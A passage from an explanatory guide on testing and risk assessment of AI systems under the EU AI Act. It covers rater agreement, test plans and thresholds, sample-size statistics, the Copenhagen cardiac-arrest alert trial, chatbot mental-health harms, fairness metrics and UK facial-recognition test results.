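People also have trouble reading matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments in which 2,699 members of the British public answered 18 questions comparing hypothetical flood risks. In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers, hardly more than the 7.2 averaged by those who read a short paragraph instead. In the second, numbering the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 raised the average from 7.6 to 10.4. Such numbers show how large each step is, and a provider can adopt them at almost no cost.

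The Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group that ran the experiments, also found that people were biased towards measures that moved a risk into a cell of another colour. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. A provider using a coloured matrix might therefore choose a small improvement that moves a risk from red to amber over a larger one that leaves it in red.

### How far raters agree

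The participants in these experiments read matrices that someone else had filled in. Studies of people who do the rating themselves have mostly found poor agreement. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that assessors of public leisure activities could rate the same hazard very differently, even after lengthy reflection. *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, a comparison of matrix-based methods for workplace safety, found that analysts mostly agreed poorly with one another and with their own earlier ratings. Field experience does not solve the problem. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, a study at a large European airline, ten accident investigators reached only low to moderate agreement on 12 real events.

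People rating AI harms can also disagree widely about how likely and how severe those harms are. For *Farsight* (2024), a project to make developers more aware of possible harms while they build prototypes, seven raters scored 895 harms, with three raters for each. They stated how strongly they agreed that each harm was likely and that it was severe. Their agreement with one another was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a measure where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

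Raters can disagree even with training and a detailed guide. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used written descriptions of every rating level and practised together for 90 minutes. Even so, differences between the replies accounted for only about 16% of the variation in their ratings of how likely harm was and 19% of the variation in their ratings of how severe it would be. The rest came from differences between the raters and from error. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where a wrong rating could be most dangerous.

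These percentages may overstate the disagreement, because the measure also falls when the replies are similar. The average deviation was only about half a point on a five-point scale. But the three psychiatrists differed consistently, so averaging their scores can produce a rating that none of them would defend. In interviews, one put avoiding direct harm first, another asked whether the reply would lead someone to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context.

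The psychiatrists' ratings of likelihood and severity were also highly correlated (0.914). They seem to have formed one overall impression of the danger and used it for both ratings. A risk matrix built on such ratings gives little more information than a single rating would.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, had much better results. Eight raters answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated the severity level from the answers. This level matched the one calculated from an earlier rater's answers in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). The percentage is not directly comparable with the other figures because it includes matches that occur by chance. The researchers had also specified which system design each threat applied to, which removed one source of disagreement.

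### What can make ratings more reliable

Written definitions seem to help most when they break a rating into questions of fact. Two people may disagree about whether a delay is "severe", but they can usually agree on whether a patient received resuscitation instructions more than a minute late. Definitions help less when people disagree about values, as the psychiatrists did about what makes a good reply. The same difficulty affects the four-level scales that assessors often use for rights. In such cases, Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving the experts' different views. In a risk file, that would mean recording each rater's score and reasons alongside any agreed rating.

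Consulting affected people can reveal hazards that the provider's staff would not think of. Second-language speakers might explain, for example, that in a panic they switch languages mid-sentence or hand the phone to a child. *AI Risk Management* describes consultation as useful for evaluating risks and for setting the criteria for accepting them, and recognises charities, advocacy groups and ombudspersons as possible representatives of affected people. Consultation may not make ratings more consistent, because people with different experiences can bring new disagreements. A provider that judged its process only by how well the raters agreed would have a reason to invite people who think alike.

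Incident databases, which collect reports of harm from AI systems already in use, can also fill gaps in a list of hazards. The provider of the emergency-call tool could search them for failures in speech recognition, in medical triage and in other alarm systems that staff relied on too much. These databases are a poor basis for estimating probability, because they rarely record how often people used a system without harm. They also tend to over-represent harms that people notice and report, such as fatal crashes. A job applicant who never learns why an employer rejected them cannot report that an AI system treated them unfairly.

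## Designing tests and testing for safety

Before release, many of a provider's risk ratings rest on guesses, such as how often the emergency-call tool will miss a cardiac arrest and what dispatchers will do when it does. Tests replace some of those guesses with measurements.

### What Article 9 requires of testing

The AI Act's rules on testing are in Article 9(6) to (8). In the European Commission's consolidated text, the first purpose of testing is to identify "the most appropriate and targeted risk management measures". Testing should therefore establish why a system fails, as well as whether it does. If the emergency-call tool misses 18 cardiac arrests, its provider should listen to those calls. If most of the callers mistook the gasping that can follow a cardiac arrest for breathing, the provider could train the model on more such calls. If most of them were on poor phone lines, cleaning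 up the audio would help more.

The draft standard *AI Risk Management* follows the same order. Clause 8, on testing, comes after the clause on evaluating risks and before the one on controlling them. The clause on control also has a heading on verifying the measures, so a provider tests first to find out what to fix and again later to check whether the fix worked.

Testing must also show that the system meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. It must take place before release, and earlier in development as appropriate, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The Act does not define the second term. It could mean a limit on the error rate observed in the test, or a limit that the true error rate must meet with a stated level of confidence. The second reading is safer because a system can do well in a small test by luck.

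Article 9(8) requires the metrics and thresholds to suit the system's intended purpose. It does not mention misuse, but a provider can hardly evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse well without testing how the system behaves in some of those cases.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), an analysis of AI assurance in public services, found that official documents leave the important choices about metrics and acceptance thresholds to providers and the bodies that use their systems. Many providers of Annex III systems also assess their own compliance, so a system may be released without anyone outside the company looking at its thresholds. The written plan therefore matters more, because it may be the only evidence that the provider set the threshold before seeing the results.

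### Writing a test plan

*AI Risk Management* defines a test plan as a detailed description of the test's objectives and the means and schedule for achieving them. The plan is a written document in the provider's risk management file. Clause 8 has headings for the test plan, test monitoring and test reporting. *AI Risk Management* defines monitoring as making sure that testing follows the plan, and a "test completion report" as a summary of the testing done.

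A plan for the emergency-call tool might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Emergency-call tool |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tool alerts the dispatcher to nearly all cardiac arrests |
| Metric | Share of arrests with no alert in the first 90 seconds |
| Threshold | At most 5%, with 95% confidence |
| Data | 600 recorded calls about arrests that hospital records confirm, none of them used in training |
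| Conditions | The release version, phone-quality audio and the alert settings that dispatchers will have |
| Stopping rule | One run through all 600 calls; a version that fails goes back to development, and its successor faces new calls |
| Who signs | A safety manager who does not report to the development team |

Test design starts with the claim to be tested, because the rest of the design depends on it. "The tool is accurate" is too vague to test. "The tool saves lives" would have to be tested in a trial with patients, not on recorded calls.

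The stopping rule prevents a provider from repeating a test until the tool passes. At 95% confidence, a tool that is exactly at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. Running ten separate tests and reporting only the best one would raise that chance to as much as 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Reusing the same 600 calls after each repair is a different problem, because the developers gradually fit the tool to those calls. New calls are scarce, however. The region in the example has only 1,000 cardiac arrests a year, so the provider would need recordings from several regions.

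Some statistical methods let a provider check the results continuously without raising the risk that a bad tool passes by luck, though the margin of error is somewhat wider. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on estimating software failure rates, uses one of them. A provider needs no special method to stop early when a tool is clearly failing, since doing so cannot let a bad tool through. For example, if the tool missed 15 of the first 50 arrests, the provider would have little reason to play it the other 550.

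Sign-off matters most when a test result is close to the limit. InfoGovANZ's *AI Testing Plan Template* (2025), a form for practitioners, assigns risk and compliance staff to challenge the evidence independently, and adds internal audit when the risk is elevated. It also calls for entry and exit criteria at each stage, which define the evidence a team must have before it moves on. A small company without a separate audit department can at least ask someone other than the developer to sign.

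*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) derives questions from Article 9(8) that a reviewer could use. They cover which alternative metrics the provider considered, what the chosen metrics fail to capture, and how the provider will keep them appropriate once the system is used in real conditions.

### Choosing the metric and the threshold

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. The emergency-call tool has the same problem. Only 1% of calls concern a cardiac arrest, so a tool that never gave an alert would be right 99% of the time.

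Two other metrics are more informative. Recall is the share of real cases that the system finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. A provider can improve either one by letting the other get worse. For example, a tool that gave an alert on every call would find every case but also give many false alerts. The emergency-call tool therefore also needs a limit on false alerts. Suppose it finds 970 of the 1,000 arrests in a year and gives a false alert on 3% of the other 99,000 calls. Dispatchers would then see 2,970 false alerts, about three for every correct one, and might start to ignore the tool's alerts.

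Composite scores such as the F-score combine recall and precision in one number. This makes models easier to compare, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that it also makes it harder to see which errors the provider has decided to tolerate. Reporting the metrics separately keeps that decision visible, although the provider then has to justify a threshold for each.

Since there is no official figure for an acceptable error rate, a provider can start from the performance of people doing the same job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that whether to compare the system with the average person or the best one depends on its role. A melanoma detector that replaced dermatologists' check-ups would have to outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplemented visits to a general practitioner might be useful even if it performed less well.

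Example figures in guidance can mislead when taken out of context. *Beyond accuracy* cites a UK testing framework with an example threshold that requires reviewers to judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That might be adequate for a tool that drafts routine letters for staff to correct. With a similar threshold, the emergency-call tool could miss up to one arrest in five.

### How many cases a test needs

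Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of cases and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a provider needs enough cases to bring that chance down to α = 0.05:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

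If a test of n cases finds no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so small tests prove little even when nothing goes wrong. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, reports a test with no false detections in 20 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%. The result passed because the limit, set in advance, was 20%. Accepting less confidence reduces the number of cases needed by relatively little. For a 5% limit, *CORE-RL* (2026), on the reliability of control software that learns by trial and error, gives 45 cases without a failure at 90% confidence and 59 at 95%.

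Most real tests find some failures. Suppose the emergency-call tool misses 18 of the 600 arrests, or 3%. The provider calculates an upper bound, the highest true miss rate at which a tool would still have at least a 5% chance of missing 18 or fewer. The standard method, Clopper–Pearson, gives about 4.4%, which is below the 5% limit, so the tool passes.

With 21 misses (3.5%), the upper bound would be slightly over 5% and the tool would fail. It would also fail with the same 3% miss rate in a smaller test, because six misses in 200 give an upper bound of about 5.8%. Even if the true miss rate were exactly 3%, a test with 600 arrests would reject the tool by chance about one time in four. *CORE-RL* points out that the number of cases needed to avoid this grows rapidly as the true rate approaches the limit. A provider that expects a close result should therefore collect more calls before the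 test.

These calculations assume that each case adds new information. Three calls from neighbours about the same collapse are closer to one case than to three. A single miss rate for all callers can also hide a much higher rate for second-language speakers, which is a matter for discrimination testing.

No test of a practical size is enough for very rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change a reviewer's mind. AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that try to elicit harmful answers, is large enough for harms that occur in 1% of answers. But if the question is whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that, 520 harmless answers reduce the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 harmless answers could not halve its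 odds against a rate half as high. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* estimates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling would take about three billion runs without a failure.

Developers of conventional software can sometimes avoid this by proving mathematically that most inputs cannot cause a failure and sampling only the rest. Nobody can yet do that for everything a frightened caller might say. For rare and catastrophic failures, a provider has to rely on limits built into the design, such as leaving the decision to a dispatcher.

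### Matching test effort to risk

In a technical specification on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC (2025) uses a system's risks to choose suitable test practices and techniques. According to a summary of the specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, testers should also use those risks to decide what to test first. The depth of testing should rise with the severity of the harm, the provider's uncertainty about it, the number of people the system reaches and how hard the harm is to undo.

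A system can rate high on one of these factors and low on another. If an emergency-call tool misses a cardiac arrest, the patient may die within minutes. A wrong mark from an exam-scoring system is much less severe, and the student can ask for a second marker. But if the system marks 500,000 students a year and gets 0.5% of the marks badly wrong, it affects 2,500 students, and some may lose a university place before anyone corrects the mistake. Both systems therefore need a large test, the emergency-call tool because its errors can be severe and irreversible, and the exam system because of its reach.

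More severe hazards cost more to test mainly because they need a stricter limit on failures. Tightening that limit from 5% to 0.1% increases the smallest possible test from 59 cases to 2,995, about fifty times as many. A provider that applied the strictest limit to every hazard would run out of money and test data, and would probably test its worst hazards less well as a result.

Testing reduces uncertainty, so a provider can start with a few dozen test cases and add more only where the results are surprising or near the limit. It should also test more when it has changed the model, entered a new country or found that its raters disagree about a risk.

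The provider's budget is still not a measure of proportionality. *AI Risk Management* is meant for providers of any size, and a small company's tool can miss just as many arrests as a large one's. A company that cannot afford the test needed to support its claim can make a narrower claim, for example by restricting the tool to one language and one type of phone system.

### The main safety tests

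The 600 recorded calls test the tool in roughly the conditions its developers built it for. Other tests cover conditions the developers may not have expected.

Testing usually starts with performance on unfamiliar data. The provider holds back all calls from certain regions, phone networks or periods, because a random sample of calls would be too similar to the training data. Related cases must also be kept together. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that photographs of one patient should not appear in both the training data and the test data for a melanoma detector, or the test may show only that the model recognises patients it has already seen. If the emergency-call tool missed 3% of cardiac arrests in familiar regions and 9% in a new one, the provider could train it on calls from the new region or exclude that region from the intended purpose.

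Robustness tests add noise and faults. The testers can replay the same calls with more and more traffic noise, crying children or gaps in the audio, and record the level at which the miss rate exceeds its limit. They should also cut the connection, delay the audio and crash the server. Unless the provider has designed a warning, the dispatcher sees the same empty screen whether the tool has stopped working or has found nothing wrong.

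The Act requires an appropriate level of robustness but again gives no number. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), on automated compliance checks for generative AI, suggests calculating the required pass rate as follows:

required rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated drop)

The floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If the floor is 90%, and the provider claims 96% in its documentation and tolerates a drop of three percentage points, the system must pass 93% of the robustness tests. The formula makes the threshold easy to check, but the provider still picks the claimed figure and the tolerance, so it can lower the threshold as far as the floor. With the same tolerance, a provider that claimed only 91% would just have to meet the 90% floor.

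A separate CEN draft on cybersecurity for AI systems, *prEN 18282*, covers resistance to attack. Testers generally check this by trying to make the system fail, for instance by disguising inputs, tampering with its data or gaining unauthorised access. Attackers change their methods when one stops working, so results from testing against a fixed list of known attacks soon go out of date.

Skilled attackers can also make a small test very informative. Kaur gives the example of a test campaign that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign would break both kinds of system 90% of the time, a failure would not change those odds. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to show that a test distinguishes safe systems from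 unsafe ones well.

To test foreseeable misuse, the provider has to create the conditions in which it occurs. To find out whether dispatchers neglect calls without an alert, it could run simulated shifts in which the tool is set to give no alert for some cardiac arrests, and compare how many of those arrests the dispatchers recognise with how many are recognised by dispatchers working without the tool. The provider would need about 150 such calls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one guessed earlier, from 15 in 20 recognised to 12 in 20. That is a lot of simulation, but the result would show whether the tool makes some patients worse off.

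### When an accurate system does not help its users

Tests with real operators show whether people make good use of a system's output. The closest real counterpart to the emergency-call tool is a model that Copenhagen's emergency service used in 2018 and 2019. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, one part of the model turned the audio into text and another classified whether the text described a cardiac arrest. The model gave dispatchers no explanation for its alerts.

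A machine learning model had found 84.1% of cardiac arrests in recorded emergency calls. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) then tested it on live calls in a randomised trial, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. When the model flagged a possible arrest, a computer randomly either showed the dispatcher the alert or suppressed it. After exclusions, 654 confirmed arrests remained, 318 with a visible alert and 336 without.

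The model remained accurate in live use, finding 85.0% of cardiac arrests in the 169,049 calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. But the alerts did not clearly help dispatchers, who recognised 93.1% of arrests with an alert and 90.5% without one, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised all 22 arrests they missed in the alert group, and recognised arrests about 20 seconds sooner on average.

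False alerts may explain some of this. In the group that saw alerts, 2,122 of 2,581 alerts (82%) were false. The model correctly classified 97.4% of calls without an arrest, but arrests were so rare that a dispatcher who ignored an alert was usually right. The lack of explanations may have made it harder to pick out the true alerts, though the trial did not test that.

The trial does not prove that the alerts were useless, because it could easily have missed a small improvement. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests, so an improvement of that size was impossible. An improvement of two or three points would still matter in a service that handles hundreds of arrests a year.

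The model also processed only about 75% of the calls that the service received, because of downtime. Assuming it would have performed equally well on the rest, it flagged about 64% of all arrests (0.85 × 0.75). A laboratory test on recordings would not normally account for downtime.

Blomberg and colleagues compare their result with an earlier trial of software that interpreted babies' heart rates during labour and alerted staff to possible danger. The trial randomised about 47,000 women in the UK and Ireland. About 0.7% of babies in each group had a poor outcome, so the alerts made no detectable difference there either. Because the trial was so large, its result is harder to attribute to chance than the Copenhagen result.

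Providers should therefore write separate claims about the model alone and about the model together with its user. The emergency-call tool's 3% miss rate supports only a claim about the model alone. To support a claim about the tool and dispatchers together, the company could run a simulation with working dispatchers before release and count how many cardiac arrests they recognise, rather than how many alerts are correct. Simulated calls are less stressful than real ones, and people who know they are being tested tend to pay more attention, so a good result would still need confirmation in real use.

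### Chatbots and psychological harm

Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, and most chatbots are not high-risk. But people talk to chatbots about suicidal thoughts, delusions and loneliness whether or not the provider intended it, and a provider that looks for foreseeable misuse will quickly find these conversations.

A chatbot may answer the same message differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how this affects refusals of harmful requests by giving each prompt 20 times, with different random settings, to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. A test that asked only once would have misclassified about 7.5% of the prompts, judged by the majority of the 20 answers. The paper recommends collecting at least three answers per prompt, and more for important decisions.

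These prompts were not about mental health, and larger recent models may be more consistent. The majority answer is also the wrong standard for a message from someone in crisis. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one answer out of 20, most of its answers are safe, and most samples of three will contain no harmful answer. By the zero-failure formula, a tester would need 59 answers to the same message for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

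Harm is harder to judge than cardiac arrest, which evaluators can confirm from hospital records. Jafari and colleagues found that even trained psychiatrists disagree about what counts as harmful. Suppose a provider collects 300 chatbot replies to messages from invented users in distress. One psychiatrist finds no harmful replies, which gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of harmful replies. Another finds 12, which gives an upper bound of about 6.4%. If the limit is 2%, the chatbot passes on the first psychiatrist's ratings but fails on the second's. A larger sample would not resolve the disagreement.

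A provider can reduce this problem by testing for specific events, such as whether the reply gave a crisis line, named a method of suicide or agreed with a delusion. It should also decide in advance how to score replies when raters disagree. For suicide risk, counting a reply as harmful if any qualified rater objects is a reasonable rule, although it will produce false alarms. Kaur notes that a stricter scoring rule also catches borderline replies, which makes the measured event more common and so easier to study with a feasible number of prompts.

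Tests of single replies can also miss psychological harm that may develop over a long relationship with a chatbot. Each reply to a lonely user might be kind and harmless on its own while the user gradually stops seeing friends. Testers can write conversations of several hundred messages and check whether the chatbot's behaviour changes. They can't simulate how those messages would affect a person over several months, so evidence of that kind of harm has to come mostly from studies of real users.

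### What functional-safety and medical-device standards add

Engineers in older industries have dealt with many of these problems. *AI Risk Management* takes its testing terms from the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software-testing standards and its definition of a risk management file from the medical-device standard ISO 14971.

ISO 14971 separates checking that a safety measure is in place from checking that it works. For the emergency-call tool, the first check would confirm that a warning appears when the connection fails. The second would confirm that dispatchers notice it during a busy shift. IEC 62366-1, a companion standard on usability, has medical device makers run evaluations with representative users on the tasks where a mistake could cause harm. Article 9 is weaker on this point. It requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer,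 but does not explicitly require them to test with people who have that background.

Functional safety engineering deals with systems that must act correctly to prevent an accident, such as emergency brakes. Its general standard, IEC 61508, defines four levels of reliability. At the highest level, a safety function that rarely has to act must fail less than once per 10,000 times it is needed. Showing that by testing alone would take almost 30,000 cases without a failure. The standard therefore also relies on evidence about the development process and the design, including self-checks, backups and a safe state the system returns to when something breaks.

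Engineers who rely on a backup also have to check that it does not fail for the same reasons as the main system. The Copenhagen figures suggest that dispatchers, who act as a backup for the emergency-call tool, often have difficulty with the same calls that the model misses. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all the cardiac arrests that the model processed, but 90.5% of those in the trial that it had flagged without telling them. The two groups are not fully comparable, because the trial excluded some types of call. If the tool and the dispatchers do tend to miss the same calls, multiplying their miss rates to estimate how often both fail would make the pair look much safer than they are.

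## Testing for discrimination

A system can have a low overall error rate and still produce much worse results for one group of people. Article 10 of the AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The article does not specify how to compare results between groups or how large a difference is acceptable.

### A test step by step

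Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply to a company whose software picks candidates for interview.

1. Choose the groups. Article 21 of the Charter lists sex, ethnic origin, language, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, among other grounds. Combinations matter too, because software can treat women and Black applicants well on average and still treat Black women badly. Each further split leaves fewer people to compare.
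2. Obtain data on the protected trait. The company could ask applicants to state their sex on a voluntary form. Guessing it from first names is easier but puts some people in the wrong group.
3. Choose a metric. The selection-rate ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. It requires no knowledge of who would have done the job well. If the tester does know the right answers, it can compare errors instead. The false positive rate is the share of people without a condition whom the system wrongly flags, and the false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of people with the condition whom it overlooks. The gap is the difference between two groups' rates.
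4. Compare the results. The software selects 100 of the 400 men (25%) and 36 of the 200 women (18%), so the ratio is 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72. Even if men and women had equal chances, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in 20.
5. Look for causes. The tester can resubmit the same CVs with different first names. If the scores stay the same, the software is reacting to something else, such as career breaks, which more women than men take.
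6. Ask whether the law allows the difference. If the software marks down career breaks, the company has to explain why a break makes someone less suitable for the job.

### Why a ratio does not settle the legal question

Under a guideline that US federal agencies issued in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The software selects 18% of the women and 25% of the men, a ratio of 0.72, which is below that level. However, the result depends on which outcome the tester counts. The software rejects 75% of the men and 82% of the women, a ratio of 0.91, which makes the same gap look small.

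EU law has no equivalent cut-off. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that gave employees protection from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court said these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller disparity could be enough if it persisted over a long period.

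A large gap may also be lawful. A warehouse that requires applicants to lift 25 kilograms will probably select fewer women. It can defend the requirement, but only if the job involves such lifting. Conversely, software can have a ratio of 1.0 and still discriminate. If it deducts points from women for being women, but selects them at the same rate as men because they are better qualified, that is direct discrimination, which EU law allows only in narrow circumstances.

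Test results are useful in court. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that if an employer's pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate. An employer that uses untested hiring software could face a similar burden of proof.

CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard, prEN 18283, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. It is still a draft, so following it does not yet create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. A final version could make tests more consistent, but courts would still decide whether a difference is justified.

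### Why groups cannot have equal error rates on every measure

Choosing a metric involves a judgment about which errors matter most, because a system usually cannot treat groups equally on all of them. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the identity behind this:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the miss rate. PPV is precision, the share of flags that are correct, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the condition. The identity follows from counting the people in a group of N. The system correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. Multiplying that number by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing the wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people without the condition gives the false positive rate.

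If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a bank's software flags loan applicants who are likely to default. In group A, 300 of 1,000 applicants would default, and in group B, 100 of 1,000. In both groups, the software misses 40% of defaulters and 60% of its flags are correct. In group A it correctly flags 180 people and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who would repay, a false positive rate of 17%. In group B it correctly flags 60 and wrongly flags 40 of the 900 who would repay, a rate of 4%. Applicants who would repay are almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B.

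The bank could adjust the software so that it wrongly flagged 10% of reliable borrowers in both groups. If it still missed 40% of defaulters, 72% of its flags would be correct in group A (180 of 250) but only 40% in group B (60 of 150). Loan officers who trusted all flags equally would then treat group B unfairly.

The same conflict lay behind a dispute over COMPAS, US software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

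Groups can still have equal error rates on every measure if they have the same base rate or the system makes no mistakes. A recorded base rate may also be wrong. Police records include only the offences that police discover, and a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. A provider should check where its figures come from before it uses the identity to excuse a gap.

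*Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025), a doctoral thesis on hiring software, responds to the conflict by reporting several fairness metrics together. This avoids picking whichever one looks best, but the provider still has to decide which gap to reduce first. The effect on people is a reasonable guide. A borrower who is wrongly flagged loses a loan, so the bank should look closely at false positives. In an emergency call, a miss is usually worse than a false alert.

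### The emergency-call tool fails for one group

The emergency-call tool missed 18 of the 600 cardiac arrests in its test and passed. Second-language speakers made 60 of those calls.

| Callers | Arrests | Missed | Miss rate | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language speakers | 60 | 6 | 10% | About 19% |
| Everyone else | 540 | 12 | 2.2% | About 3.6% |
| All callers | 600 | 18 | 3% | About 4.4% |

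The limit was 5%, so the tool passes overall but fails for second-language speakers. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the tool worked equally well for all callers, six or more of the 18 misses would fall in this small group less than 1% of the time. In the example region, where second-language speakers report 100 arrests a year, a 10% miss rate would mean about ten missed arrests instead of two.

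The four-fifths guideline would not flag this disparity. The tool finds 90% of arrests among second-language speakers and 97.8% among everyone else, a ratio of 0.92, which is above the guideline's threshold of 0.8. Yet its miss rate is 4.5 times as high for second-language speakers. Chouldechova's identity does not justify the gap, because both groups have the same base rate of 1%.

The small group also makes the test hard to pass. With only 60 calls, a tool meets the 5% limit only if it misses none, and a tool with a true miss rate of 3% would do that about one time in six. The provider therefore needs far more calls from second-language speakers than a sample proportional to the population would include, probably from several regions. It also needs calls from them that did not involve cardiac arrest, because false alerts can't be measured on recordings of cardiac arrests.

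To find the cause, the provider could have a person transcribe the six missed calls and run the transcripts through the part of the model that recognises cardiac arrests. If the model then raised an alert, the fault would probably be in speech recognition, and training on recordings of more accents might fix it. If it still missed the arrests, the callers may have described them in words that the model had not learned, such as a literal translation of "he's gone".

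### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare groups, a tester needs to know who belongs to them, and data protection law restricts the use of some of that information. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of special categories of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex, age and first language are not on the list, but first language can reveal ethnic origin, and hospital records of cardiac arrests are health data.

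Under an exception in Article 10(5) of the original AI Act, only providers of high-risk systems could use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus extends this legal basis to AI systems and models more widely, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. Using the data must be strictly necessary. An organisation has to consider non-sensitive or synthetic data first, replace names with codes, control access, limit sharing and delete the data in good time. Orrick notes that the amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias, so this testing is optional for providers of systems outside the high-risk class.

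The wider exception removes an obstacle, since a company could previously have worried that checking for racial bias would itself break the law. It also creates a risk, because a file that records job applicants' ethnicity or religion could do great harm if it leaked or a manager used it for another purpose. The requirement to try other data first reduces that risk but may weaken the test. For example, synthetic voices with foreign accents could reveal a fault in speech recognition, but they would not behave like a frightened caller who switches languages mid-sentence.

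Permission to use data doesn't help if nobody has collected it. Emergency services rarely ask callers for their first language, so the provider might have staff listen to the recordings and judge who is a second-language speaker. Their mistakes would tend to make the difference in miss rates between second-language and native speakers look smaller. If the listeners correctly identified all 60 second-language speakers but also included 30 native speakers with strong regional accents, the group's expected miss rate would fall from 10% to about 7%.

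### UK tests of police facial recognition

The UK is outside the EU, but its tests of police facial recognition are a detailed public example of this kind of work. Officers submit a photograph of an unknown person, often from CCTV, and software looks for similar faces in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of one test, the database holds about 19 million custody photographs and is searched around 25,000 times a month. A match threshold sets how similar two faces must be for the software to return a possible match.

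The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, tested the database's software, made by Cognitec. The results, in NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), became public in December 2025. NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, who had stated their own ethnicity and gender and agreed to further testing. It added about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white women and men. The volunteer was in the reference database in 3,513 searches, so the software should have found them, and was absent from it in another 3,914, so any match was false.

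| Result | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match, Asian people | 100.0% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Correct match, Black people | 99.8% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Correct match, white people | 99.7% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| False match, Asian people | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| False match, Black people | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| False match, white people | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0% |
| False match, Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% |
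| False match, Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| False match, white women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, Black people as a whole had a false match rate of 5.5%, which hid the difference between 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches but introduced another inequality, because the software then missed 13% of Black people who were in the database and only 2% of Asian people.

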